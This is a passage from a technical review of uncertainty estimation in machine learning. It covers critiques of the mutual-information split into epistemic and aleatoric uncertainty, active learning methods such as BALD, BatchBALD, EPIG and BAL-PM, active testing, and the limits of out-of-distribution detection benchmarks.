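|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
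| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

If the coin is fair, no amount of tossing will remove any uncertainty about the next toss. If it lands heads 99 times in 100, tossing will remove more than three times as much uncertainty as the mutual information of 0.19 indicates. That figure is an average over the model's beliefs about the coin's bias. It would be correct on average for coins from a mint that produced every bias equally often, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

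Bickford Smith and colleagues proved that the mutual information is the best estimate of the long-run fall under the model's own beliefs, if the penalty is squared error and unlimited data would single out one setting of the parameters. This estimate can still be far from the actual fall. If the penalty were absolute error, the best estimate would be the median instead of the mean, and the median for this coin is 0.13.

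Predictive uncertainty can even grow with more data. If the first two tosses land heads, the model gives heads a 75% probability on the next toss, and its predictive entropy falls to 0.56 nats. The mutual information is 0.10 nats, but if the coin is fair, more tosses will eventually bring the entropy back up to 0.69.

Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated flips of a fair coin and, in a similar problem, draws from a bell curve. They gave the model 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and averaged the results over 50 repeats. The mutual information was a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty when there were few observations, and it improved with more. Inference was exact in these tests, so the error came entirely from the model's inaccurate predictions of future data. Approximate inference in a neural network would add further error.

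### Conflict and ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues had already questioned whether mutual information measures ignorance. A uniform belief about a coin's bias usually represents knowing nothing about the coin, yet the formula classes most of its uncertainty as aleatoric. Mutual information is highest when belief is split evenly between the coin always landing heads and always landing tails. That belief reflects a great deal of knowledge, since a single toss would show which is true. They concluded that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

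This objection is weaker if the aim is to predict how much entropy data will remove, because in that extreme case one toss would remove all the entropy. The objection matters more when engineers take a low score as evidence that the model has learned its subject.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubted that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A completely ignorant model should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If those two maximums are equal and the parts add up, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even if the coin is noisy.

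They then trained ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using between 1% and 100% of the training images. In three of the four cases, the average member entropy started high and fell as the training set grew, so more data removed part of the supposedly permanent uncertainty. The mutual information was low even for small training sets on which the networks performed badly, so it understated how much the models had yet to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues remarked that, for results like these, it would have been more accurate to assume that all the predictive entropy would vanish than to use the mutual information.

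The choice of method also affected the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all the extra uncertainty counted as epistemic, while with the ensemble both kinds increased.

### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to replace the two labels with a definition based on the decision that someone has to make. Let $z$ be the unknown quantity, $a$ an action and $\ell(a, z)$ the loss from taking that action when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty in a belief $p$ is the expected loss of the best available action:

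$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a, z)]$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error $(a - z)^2$, the best choice is the mean of $p$, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is $-\log a(z)$, the expected loss is $H[p] + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)$, which is smallest at $a = p$, where it equals the entropy $H[p]$. Variance and entropy are therefore the right measures for different tasks.

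A clinic might need neither. Suppose that missing a disease carries a loss of 20, an unnecessary referral a loss of 1, and a correct decision no loss. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, the best action is to refer, with an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 5% chance, referral is still slightly better than dismissal, but its expected loss is 0.95. Measured by expected loss, the second patient's case is more uncertain, but the first has higher entropy (0.69 nats against 0.20).

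How much of this uncertainty data could remove depends on how people gather the data. For $m$ new examples collected under a policy $\pi$, the expected reduction is

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

where the average runs over the datasets that the real world might supply. Letting $m$ grow without limit splits uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. A car company that collects only daytime footage may never reduce its model's uncertainty about roads at night, so that uncertainty is reducible under one policy and irreducible under another. The definition applies to any learning method, including one with no distribution over weights.

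*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) also builds uncertainty measures from loss functions. It extends these measures to models that output a set of probability distributions, partly because a single uniform distribution can represent either knowing nothing or knowing that all outcomes are equally likely, with no way to tell which.

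The decision-based definition is precise, but the quantity it defines is still hard to estimate. Nobody knows what future data will look like, so researchers simulate them from the model's own predictions, which is what went wrong with the coin. They also often assume an exact Bayesian update that the real training procedure does not perform. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the effect of a limited number of new examples instead of an infinite number, and checking a model against outside data before trusting it.

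### Separating the two in practice

Even if the labels are imprecise, the two scores could be useful if one responded to missing data and the other to noise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods, all but one with 50-layer networks on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions that the entropy formula can split in two. For all twelve, the two parts ranked images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

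Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by combining two separate estimators: the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of each class. The Mahalanobis score was the best at telling damaged images from clean ones and was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. However, the researchers had tuned it on damage of the same kind and severity as in the test, and its lead disappeared when they made the damage one level worse.

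de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, replied that correlation alone does not prove failure. If hard images tend to be both rare and ambiguous, two accurate scores must rise together. Their test changes one source of uncertainty at a time. They shrink the training set, which should raise only the epistemic score, and they shuffle some of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric score.

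No method passed completely on the four smaller datasets in the main comparison. Splitting entropy worked better than Kendall and Gal's method of predicting the noise, whose epistemic score rose strongly with shuffled labels. The most encouraging result came from a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its mutual information closely tracked the errors caused by missing data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with those caused by shuffled labels. The average entropy of its members responded to shuffled labels, but it also correlated with training set size, at about 0.95 in magnitude.

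The two groups' results on small training sets conflict. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues saw the average member entropy rise with more data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall. Training time may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues gave small training sets proportionally more passes, which can make networks overconfident, while networks that train too briefly keep giving high-entropy predictions.

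The separation failed for pretrained networks. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an 18-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, and each score had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong source of uncertainty. Because all three copies started from the same weights, the test does not distinguish the effect of pretraining from that of a shared starting point. Fine-tuning copies of one model is common, however.

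These tests also measure averages over whole datasets, so a method could pass them and still mislabel individual images, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. They advise against using the split in high-stakes settings without testing it there first.

### Choosing data and explaining errors

The coin example suggests why mutual information can still be useful for choosing which examples to label. Under a uniform belief, heads and tails are equally informative about the bias, so one more toss provides exactly 0.19 nats of information about $\theta$, whatever the coin's true bias. Mutual information is therefore accurate for the next toss even when it is badly wrong about the long run. In simulations, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it tracked the information gained about the parameters from one new observation better than it tracked the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. Active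 learning acquires labels a few at a time, so it depends on the short-run gain. In their active-learning tests, mutual information chose better examples than predictive entropy did, although predictive entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall.

The labels can also help engineers work out why a model fails. In Kendall and Gal's depth maps, predicted noise was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, while epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training set, such as people. In one street scene the network failed to mark the footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty was high there. An engineer might try a better sensor where predicted noise is high and more training images where epistemic uncertainty is high. But these images were hand-picked. Kendall and Gal also found that a network modelling only one kind of uncertainty ranked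 pixels in much the same order as a network modelling only the other, and they suggested that each kind was compensating for the absence of the other.

De Jong and colleagues give a similar example for systems already in use. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the system should ask a person, and if something blocks the view, it should take another picture. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, argue that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other, and favour a spectrum of uncertainties suited to practical tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an estimator for the specific task, such as deciding when to abstain. This avoids referring only epistemic cases to people, a mistake the two labels can lead to. A doctor who also knows the patient's history can sometimes resolve a case that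 a model given only the scan treats as pure noise.

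## Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label. It starts with a small labelled training set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. A program trains a model on the labelled set, scores every input in the pool with an acquisition function, and sends the highest-scoring inputs to an expert to label. It then adds the newly labelled examples to the training set and repeats the process.

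Active learning belongs to the safety case because epistemic uncertainty marks gaps that data can fill. Labeling an unfamiliar case can teach the model to handle similar ones, whereas a warning only passes the case to a person. Active learning also tests the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate reflects what the model has yet to learn, examples chosen with it should improve the model faster than random ones. On the ship-propulsion records used by Foong and colleagues, examples chosen using MC dropout with one hidden layer did worse than random ones.

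### BALD with dropout

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) used mutual information, the BALD score, as an acquisition function for image networks, estimating it from repeated dropout passes. The main test started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added the ten highest-scoring images, with their labels, at each step. The table gives the number of images that had to be added, averaged over three runs.

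| Acquisition function | Images to reach 10% error | Images to reach 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio (one minus the top averaged probability) | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation across passes | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

On MNIST, BALD needed 40% as many labelled images as random selection to reach 5% error. The variation ratio, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, needed even fewer. MNIST has few ambiguous digits, so BALD has little aleatoric uncertainty to subtract.

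A test on skin lesions was closer to clinical use. The dataset had 900 images, 173 of them malignant. The network, pretrained on ImageNet, began with 100 labelled lesions and gained 100 more each round. With BALD, its AUROC rose faster than with random choice, and it found more of the malignant images. After four rounds it did better than a network trained on every available image, which scored 71 on one test split and 75 on the other. Gal and colleagues suggested that BALD had avoided near-identical images with conflicting labels. The evidence is weak because there were only two splits, each with 200 test images, and scores differed widely between them. The variation ratio failed because it gave every image in the pool the same value.

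*Galaxy Zoo* applied BALD where labels are slow to collect. Volunteers look at telescope images and answer questions such as whether a galaxy has a bar through its centre. An earlier round took 14 months and about 60 million answers to cover 304,122 galaxies. At the volunteers' pace in 2019, a newer survey of 350,000 galaxies would have taken about five years. Volunteers often disagree, so the network predicts the share who would give each answer and treats the vote count as a random draw with that probability. BALD can then discount disagreement among volunteers and select galaxies for which the network's predictions differ between dropout passes.

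Choosing which galaxies to label reduced the number of labelled galaxies needed by up to 35–60%, depending on the feature. The researchers measured this reduction in a simulation on Galaxy Zoo 2 data, not through live requests to volunteers. They chose the dropout rate of 0.5 arbitrarily, although higher rates generally give higher uncertainty estimates.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

Retraining a deep network after every label keeps the expert waiting too long, so programs usually select images for labeling in batches. The simplest method is to take the images with the highest BALD scores. But near-identical images get near-identical scores, so a batch may include several of them even though labeling one would be enough.

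*BatchBALD* instead scores the information that all $b$ labels in a batch would jointly give about the weights:

$$I[y_1,\dots,y_b;\, W] = H[y_1,\dots,y_b] - \mathbb{E}_{p(W \mid D)}\big[H[y_1,\dots,y_b \mid W]\big]$$

Suppose there are four equally probable networks, each of which puts all its probability on one digit for each image. Images A and A′ are near-duplicates. Networks 1 and 2 classify both as the digit 1, and networks 3 and 4 classify both as the digit 7. Network 1 classifies image B as the digit 1, and the other three classify it as the digit 7.

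| Batch | Sum of separate BALD scores (nats) | Joint score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 1.26 | 1.04 |

Adding the separate scores favours the duplicates, but the second duplicate's label would split the networks into the same two pairs as the first. Labelling A and B can also separate network 1 from network 2.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD adds one image at a time, choosing the one that raises the joint score most. The gains diminish as the batch grows, and for scores with this property, a general theorem guarantees that this method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible score. Calculating the joint entropy still takes a lot of computation because it sums over every combination of labels, and ten images with ten possible digits each have ten billion combinations. BatchBALD computes the entropy exactly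 for about the first four images and then estimates it from 10,000 sampled combinations. It must also apply the same dropout patterns to every image, because otherwise the score would not reflect which images divide the networks in the same way.

On MNIST, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. BALD had needed 335 in the 2017 experiment, so changes to the network and its training saved more labels than the new score did. BatchBALD took slightly longer to run than BALD with the same batch size, but much less time than requesting labels one by one.

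BatchBALD's advantage was clearer when the pool contained three slightly noisy copies of every digit. BALD then did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still did well. On a set of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes, BALD was no better than random choice, and BatchBALD beat both. The saving was smaller with a pretrained network on a larger collection of photographs, where BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy and BALD needed 1,330.

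Large batches remained a problem because the computation needed for the exact joint score grows exponentially with batch size. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposed a faster approximation.

### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD treats all information about the weights as equally valuable, even if it doesn't affect the predictions someone needs. In one experiment in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024), half the pool was pictures of clothing, which don't help a model read digits. BALD needed 307 labels to reach 96% accuracy on the digits, while a competing method needed 240.

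An example adapted from *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens. A model has to predict a function at inputs between 0 and 1. It uses a Gaussian process with covariance $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2}$, so values at distant points are practically unrelated, and every reading has a noise variance of 1. The model already has one reading at 0.5. The BALD score of a new reading at $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+v)$, where $v$ is the model's current variance at $x$.

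| Place of next reading | Variance $v$ | BALD score (nats) | Information about the function at 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 | practically 0 |

BALD selects the reading at 10, which gives no useful information about the function between 0 and 1. Further readings at 20, 30 and 40 would each score another 0.35 nats and be just as useless. Bickford Smith and colleagues proved that, with more such readings spaced further apart, the total BALD score can grow without limit while the information about the required predictions falls to zero.

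Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), needs a sample of target inputs $x_*$, the inputs on which the model has to perform well. It measures how much the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of a random target:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\big[\,I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big]$$

To compute it for classification, the program runs the sampled networks on the candidate and the target. If the networks that give the candidate one label also tend to give the target a particular label, labelling the candidate helps predict the target. With $M$ targets, this takes roughly $M$ times as much computation as BALD. The targets themselves need no labels, so a hospital could aim for accuracy on patients whose scans cannot be labelled because of privacy rules.

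On a simulated two-dimensional problem with a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting points at the extremes, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, since a larger pool contains more unusual inputs. On three standard telescope, satellite and speech datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both random forests and dropout networks.

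EPIG also beat BALD and random choice on three versions of MNIST. Its lead over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG did nearly as well when the researchers drew the targets from this mixed pool, without specifying which digits mattered.

EPIG still depends on the model's assumptions. In the example above, the covariance function was given, but in practice a modeller often has to learn its settings too. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not account for how a new label would help the modeller learn those settings.

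*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained tabular models, which take labelled examples as part of their input. The method adds a candidate to the input with each of its possible labels in turn and measures how the predictions for the targets change. Because the weights stay fixed, the score uses the same update that the model will make once the real label arrives, which is not the case with an ordinary network.

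### Unlabelled data and the strength of random choice

A network can learn from the images in the pool before anyone labels them. The 2017 experiments suggested that this could reduce error more than carefully choosing which images to label. With 1,000 labelled digits, the error was 4.66% with random selection and 1.80% with BALD, but a published method that also learned from the unlabelled digits had reached 0.84%.

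Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, combined the two approaches. They trained an encoder on the unlabelled images, froze it, and used active learning only to train a small prediction module on top. The encoder learns which inputs are alike, so labels aren't needed for that. The small module is also quick to retrain. On CIFAR-10, one step of active learning fell from 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

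Pretraining improved accuracy substantially but also exposed a weakness in BALD, which clearly beat random choice in only two of four combinations of encoder and prediction module on MNIST. EPIG was more reliable, and it beat random choice, BALD and six other methods on a version of ImageNet with eleven broad classes.

Other evidence is less favourable to active learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite four studies of image classification in which no acquisition method reliably beat random choice once the model had used the unlabelled data. They reply that such studies mostly use tidy pools, where almost every image is relevant and random choice does unusually well. They add that most earlier Bayesian tests used BALD.

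Their own results partly support this reply. Active learning beat random choice by the most when the pool was full of irrelevant classes. In the ImageNet test, BALD and EPIG both selected proportionally more images from the ten named classes than random choice did, and fewer from the catch-all class "other". Some of the benefit may come from finding relevant images, which a team could also do by cleaning the pool first. Cleaning would be hard for rare and dangerous cases, though, because nobody knows in advance what they look like. Finding relevant images also doesn't explain the whole benefit, because EPIG with pretrained encoders beat random choice on ordinary MNIST, a fairly tidy pool.

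### The bias in chosen data

Active learning fills the training set with unusual examples, so the set no longer represents the population. The average loss on these examples usually overstates the model's true error rate, and training the model to minimise that loss optimises a slightly different objective from the intended one.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, showed how to remove this bias. Instead of always taking the top score, the program draws examples at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Suppose the pool has $N$ examples and the program labels $M$ of them. If it drew the $m$-th with probability $q_m$, and a uniform draw would have picked that example with probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, then the example's loss gets the weight

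$$v_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{u_m}{q_m}\right)$$

With a pool of 1,000 examples and 100 labels, the first example drawn gets a weight of 0.19 if it had ten times the uniform probability of selection, and 1.90 if it had half. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as every remaining example has some chance of being selected at each draw.

The correction helped linear regression, where a few extreme points can pull the line away from the rest of the data. But it made Bayesian neural networks slightly worse or left them about the same. Farquhar and colleagues explained that such networks overfit, which makes their training loss too low, while choosing hard examples makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, and the correction removes only the second. They recommend it for models that overfit little and for measuring the error of a finished model, where overfitting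 to the test labels is not an issue.

The last of these uses matters for safety because the reliability of a measured error rate depends on the quality of the test, and test labels can cost as much as training labels. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used the same weights to choose test examples. Ideally, the program would draw each example with probability proportional to the model's loss on it, and a single weighted example would then give the exact average loss. Nobody knows the losses until the examples are labeled, so a second model, called a surrogate, estimates them.

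Suppose the model under test gives one of two classes 99%. Its expected loss is 0.056 nats by its own probabilities, but 2.31 nats if the surrogate gives each class 50%, which makes active testing about 41 times as likely to select the example. Using the tested model as its own surrogate would therefore tend to miss its confident errors. Active testing also has to include aleatoric uncertainty, because noisy cases add to the error rate even though training on them would improve the model little.

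Active testing estimated the loss much more precisely than uniform sampling did with the same number of labels. But the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the test pool, so it gives little information about dangers the pool leaves out.

### Human preferences for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a preference model learns to predict these choices. It usually gives each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that

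$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The labels are expensive. They are also noisy, since people typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried BALD with an ensemble of fine-tuned language models and found no benefit over choosing examples at random.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, blamed poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches. Their method, BAL-PM, adds two scores. One is the BALD score from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The other favours prompts whose features lie far from those of prompts already selected, and like DDU it treats sparse regions of feature space as unfamiliar. BAL-PM updates this second score after every selection, so choosing one prompt lowers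 the scores of similar prompts. This takes much less computation than BatchBALD's joint entropy.

They tested the method on existing human judgements of Reddit post summaries. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on held-out Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it had not trained on. BALD was again no better than random choice on Reddit, though it helped on news. The reduction in labels on Reddit was similar with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

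BAL-PM might save fewer labels on a pool with fewer repeated prompts. This pool had about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so avoiding repeats was especially valuable. Nearly all the prompts in BAL-PM's batches were distinct, compared with only about 70% in BALD's. Melo and colleagues also warned that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across feature space.

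Recent papers differ on which comparisons are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties, pairs of answers with almost equal scores, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to each problem's difficulty. BALD, by contrast, scores such a pair zero if every network in the ensemble rates it 50/50. Other methods use the language model's own entropy. One baseline in *CoAct* (2026) first selects prompts with high entropy and then keeps the pairs with the least certain preferences.

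*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) poses the most direct challenge. It compared a similar two-stage method with random choice, using the same number of labels for each, and trained language models directly on preferences between answers they had just generated. Active selection had little advantage. The paper suggests that a strong pretrained model already produces a rich and relevant set of answers, so careful selection adds less.

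This does not contradict the BAL-PM result, because the acquisition method and the task both differed. BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed to predict human choices from a fixed pool. Melo and colleagues left to future work the question of whether a language model trained with the resulting preference model would behave better.

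## Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs validates an uncertainty estimate

Checking an uncertainty estimate with active learning is slow, because someone has to label data and retrain the network. Researchers more often use a quicker test of how well the estimate separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. DDU's scores on house numbers came from this test, and *AP-OOD* (2026) applied it to text summarisation.

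A researcher trains a network on part of one image collection, such as CIFAR-10. The researcher then mixes the held-out images with images from another collection, such as house numbers, and records the network's uncertainty on each one. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates the two collections. The test is easy to set up because the second collection needs no labels.

Researchers commonly infer from a high detection score that the estimate measures epistemic uncertainty, but this inference is not sound in general. The reasoning is that a network lacks knowledge about images unlike its training data, so an estimate that rises on such images seems to track that lack. This would follow if the two collections of images differed only in familiarity and the network always knew less about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, but neither condition always holds.

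### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, discuss the puzzling finding that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 images assigns a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The usual explanation is that the two collections have roughly the same average pixel values but house numbers vary less, so they lie in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. A detector that flagged high density would therefore do better than chance at telling the two collections apart, but only because house numbers are plainer pictures. Another method they describe corrects the density for an image's complexity, measured by its size after compression. Compressed size alone gives some clue to which collection an image came from, even though the compression program has learned nothing from the training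 data.

A worse model of the training data can even get a better score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which the former OATML student Tim Rudner co-wrote, gives an example. Suppose the training data are single numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model has learned this curve exactly, and another wrongly centres it at a huge negative number. Each model flags numbers to which it gives a low density. The table shows each model's AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar data, the last adapted from Zhang and Wischik.

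| Model | Unfamiliar data centred on 2 | Centred on −2 | Packed closely around 0 (standard deviation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct centre | 85.5 | 85.5 | 6.3 |
| Centre far too low | 92.1 | 7.9 | 50.0 |

The wrong model scores better in the first column because its error happens to help on that test set. The correct model does far worse than guessing in the last column because the unfamiliar numbers all fall where training data are densest.

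Li and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a 50-layer network, much as DDU does, and tested how well these Gaussians detected images from ImageNet-OOD, a set drawn from classes outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance of the features with a trivial one that ignores how features vary together, the fit to ImageNet got worse but detection steadily improved.

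The test sets can be faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6 for a detector on scanned documents. The supposedly new class, memos, had been in the training set, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training set and retrained the network, the detector scored 91.1 on them. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair, so this mistake seems rare in standard tests. A better-documented fault is test images that show objects from familiar classes. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that such images make up more than half of some widely used test sets for ImageNet.

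### Confident on new inputs, unsure on old ones

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of test set. A classifier has to learn only the distinctions its labels require. They imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs and then shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has some of the features the network uses to tell the two animals apart, the network may confidently call it a dog.

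Li and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the aeroplane thought experiment. They trained an 18-layer network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), on which it reached 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. A score based on distance in feature space detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing. This is feature collapse, which DUQ, SNGP and DDU try to prevent by constraining the network. Li and colleagues tested ordinary networks, so the result does not show how well those constraints would have worked.

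Li and colleagues separated two causes of failure for larger networks trained on ImageNet. To see how much information the features contained, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both ImageNet and the unfamiliar collection. No real detector has that advantage, yet on the harder collections even the oracle could not fully separate new ImageNet examples from unfamiliar ones. They call the shortfall irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might have done better.

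The other cause is that a detector has no information about which features to use. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the distance score rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Balachandran's results point to the same cause. Across 19 settings without contamination, a linear classifier with access to the labels scored between 87 and 100, and no detector without labels matched it.

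A network with no "dog" class can only be wrong about a dog, so a confident answer there is a dangerous failure. On other unfamiliar inputs, confidence may be justified. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set an uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, and it also accepted between 95% and 96% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. They count this as a failure of detection, but SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, using sentences from image captions, so the model may well have been right to be confident. On a dataset adapted from questions about Wikipedia, 83% to 88% of examples passed.

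A network can also be rightly unsure about a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, such as a computer on a desk, but have only one official label. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet, and using uncertainty to separate them from ImageNet-OOD gave an AUROC of only about 60. Mutual information is supposed to avoid confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity, but the strong correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet suggest that it often does not.

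### More data, Bayesian methods and scale

OATML's case depends on epistemic uncertainty being the right signal for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues dispute this because, as familiar training data grow without limit, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. They illustrated this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, in which only the final layer was Bayesian. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than one with no posterior.

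This argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight, but they never determine the weights attached to the black corner pixels of digit images. A posterior over all the weights could therefore remain uncertain about some unfamiliar inputs indefinitely. Li and colleagues' experiment left out most of this uncertainty because it fixed everything below the final layer, so its result counts more heavily against low-compute methods that put a posterior on the last layer only. The remaining uncertainty is not necessarily useful, since the corner weights led to bad predictions on noisy images.

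Detection improved slowly as networks grew. With softmax confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, an 18-layer network also accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images, while the largest model tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. The average across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images was 66.5%. Even with the largest model's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect.

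Training on unfamiliar examples has its own drawbacks. Li and colleagues used outlier exposure, training an 18-layer network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. The network became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of its own classes fell by more than ten points. The researchers also tried adding an extra class for everything else. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Rudner and Toner had foreseen this problem with a "none of the above" option.

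### Four meanings of out-of-distribution

Part of the problem is that researchers use "out-of-distribution" for very different things. The common definition, any difference from the training distribution, is too broad. Doubling the share of trucks in a dataset changes its distribution without adding any unfamiliar pictures.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticised this definition and replaced it with four types of distribution. Plausible examples are a brightened photograph of a truck (transformed), an eye scan from a second hospital (related), a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles (complement) and an image made by a generative network (synthetic). A detector should flag the house number, but a good classifier should recognise the brightened truck. Farquhar and Gal argued that the ambiguity was itself a risk, because people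 may believe they have made progress on unfamiliar data in general when they have made it only in limited cases. They offered a template for stating which kinds of shift a paper covers.

Others had raised parts of this complaint before. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, objected to treating any different dataset as out-of-distribution and argued that tests should use differences in meaning that matter for a specified task. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared 14 pairs of datasets and distinguished changes of background from changes of meaning. The two main approaches to detection behaved differently on the two kinds of change, so an average over both is a poor measure of performance on either.

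### A harder set of images

By 2023 the standard pairs had also become too easy. Vision transformers scored over 99.5 when separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, which left almost no room to compare methods. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called the choice of pairs arbitrary and proposed to generate test images from the training set instead. (Jishnu Mukhoti had also led the work on DDU.)

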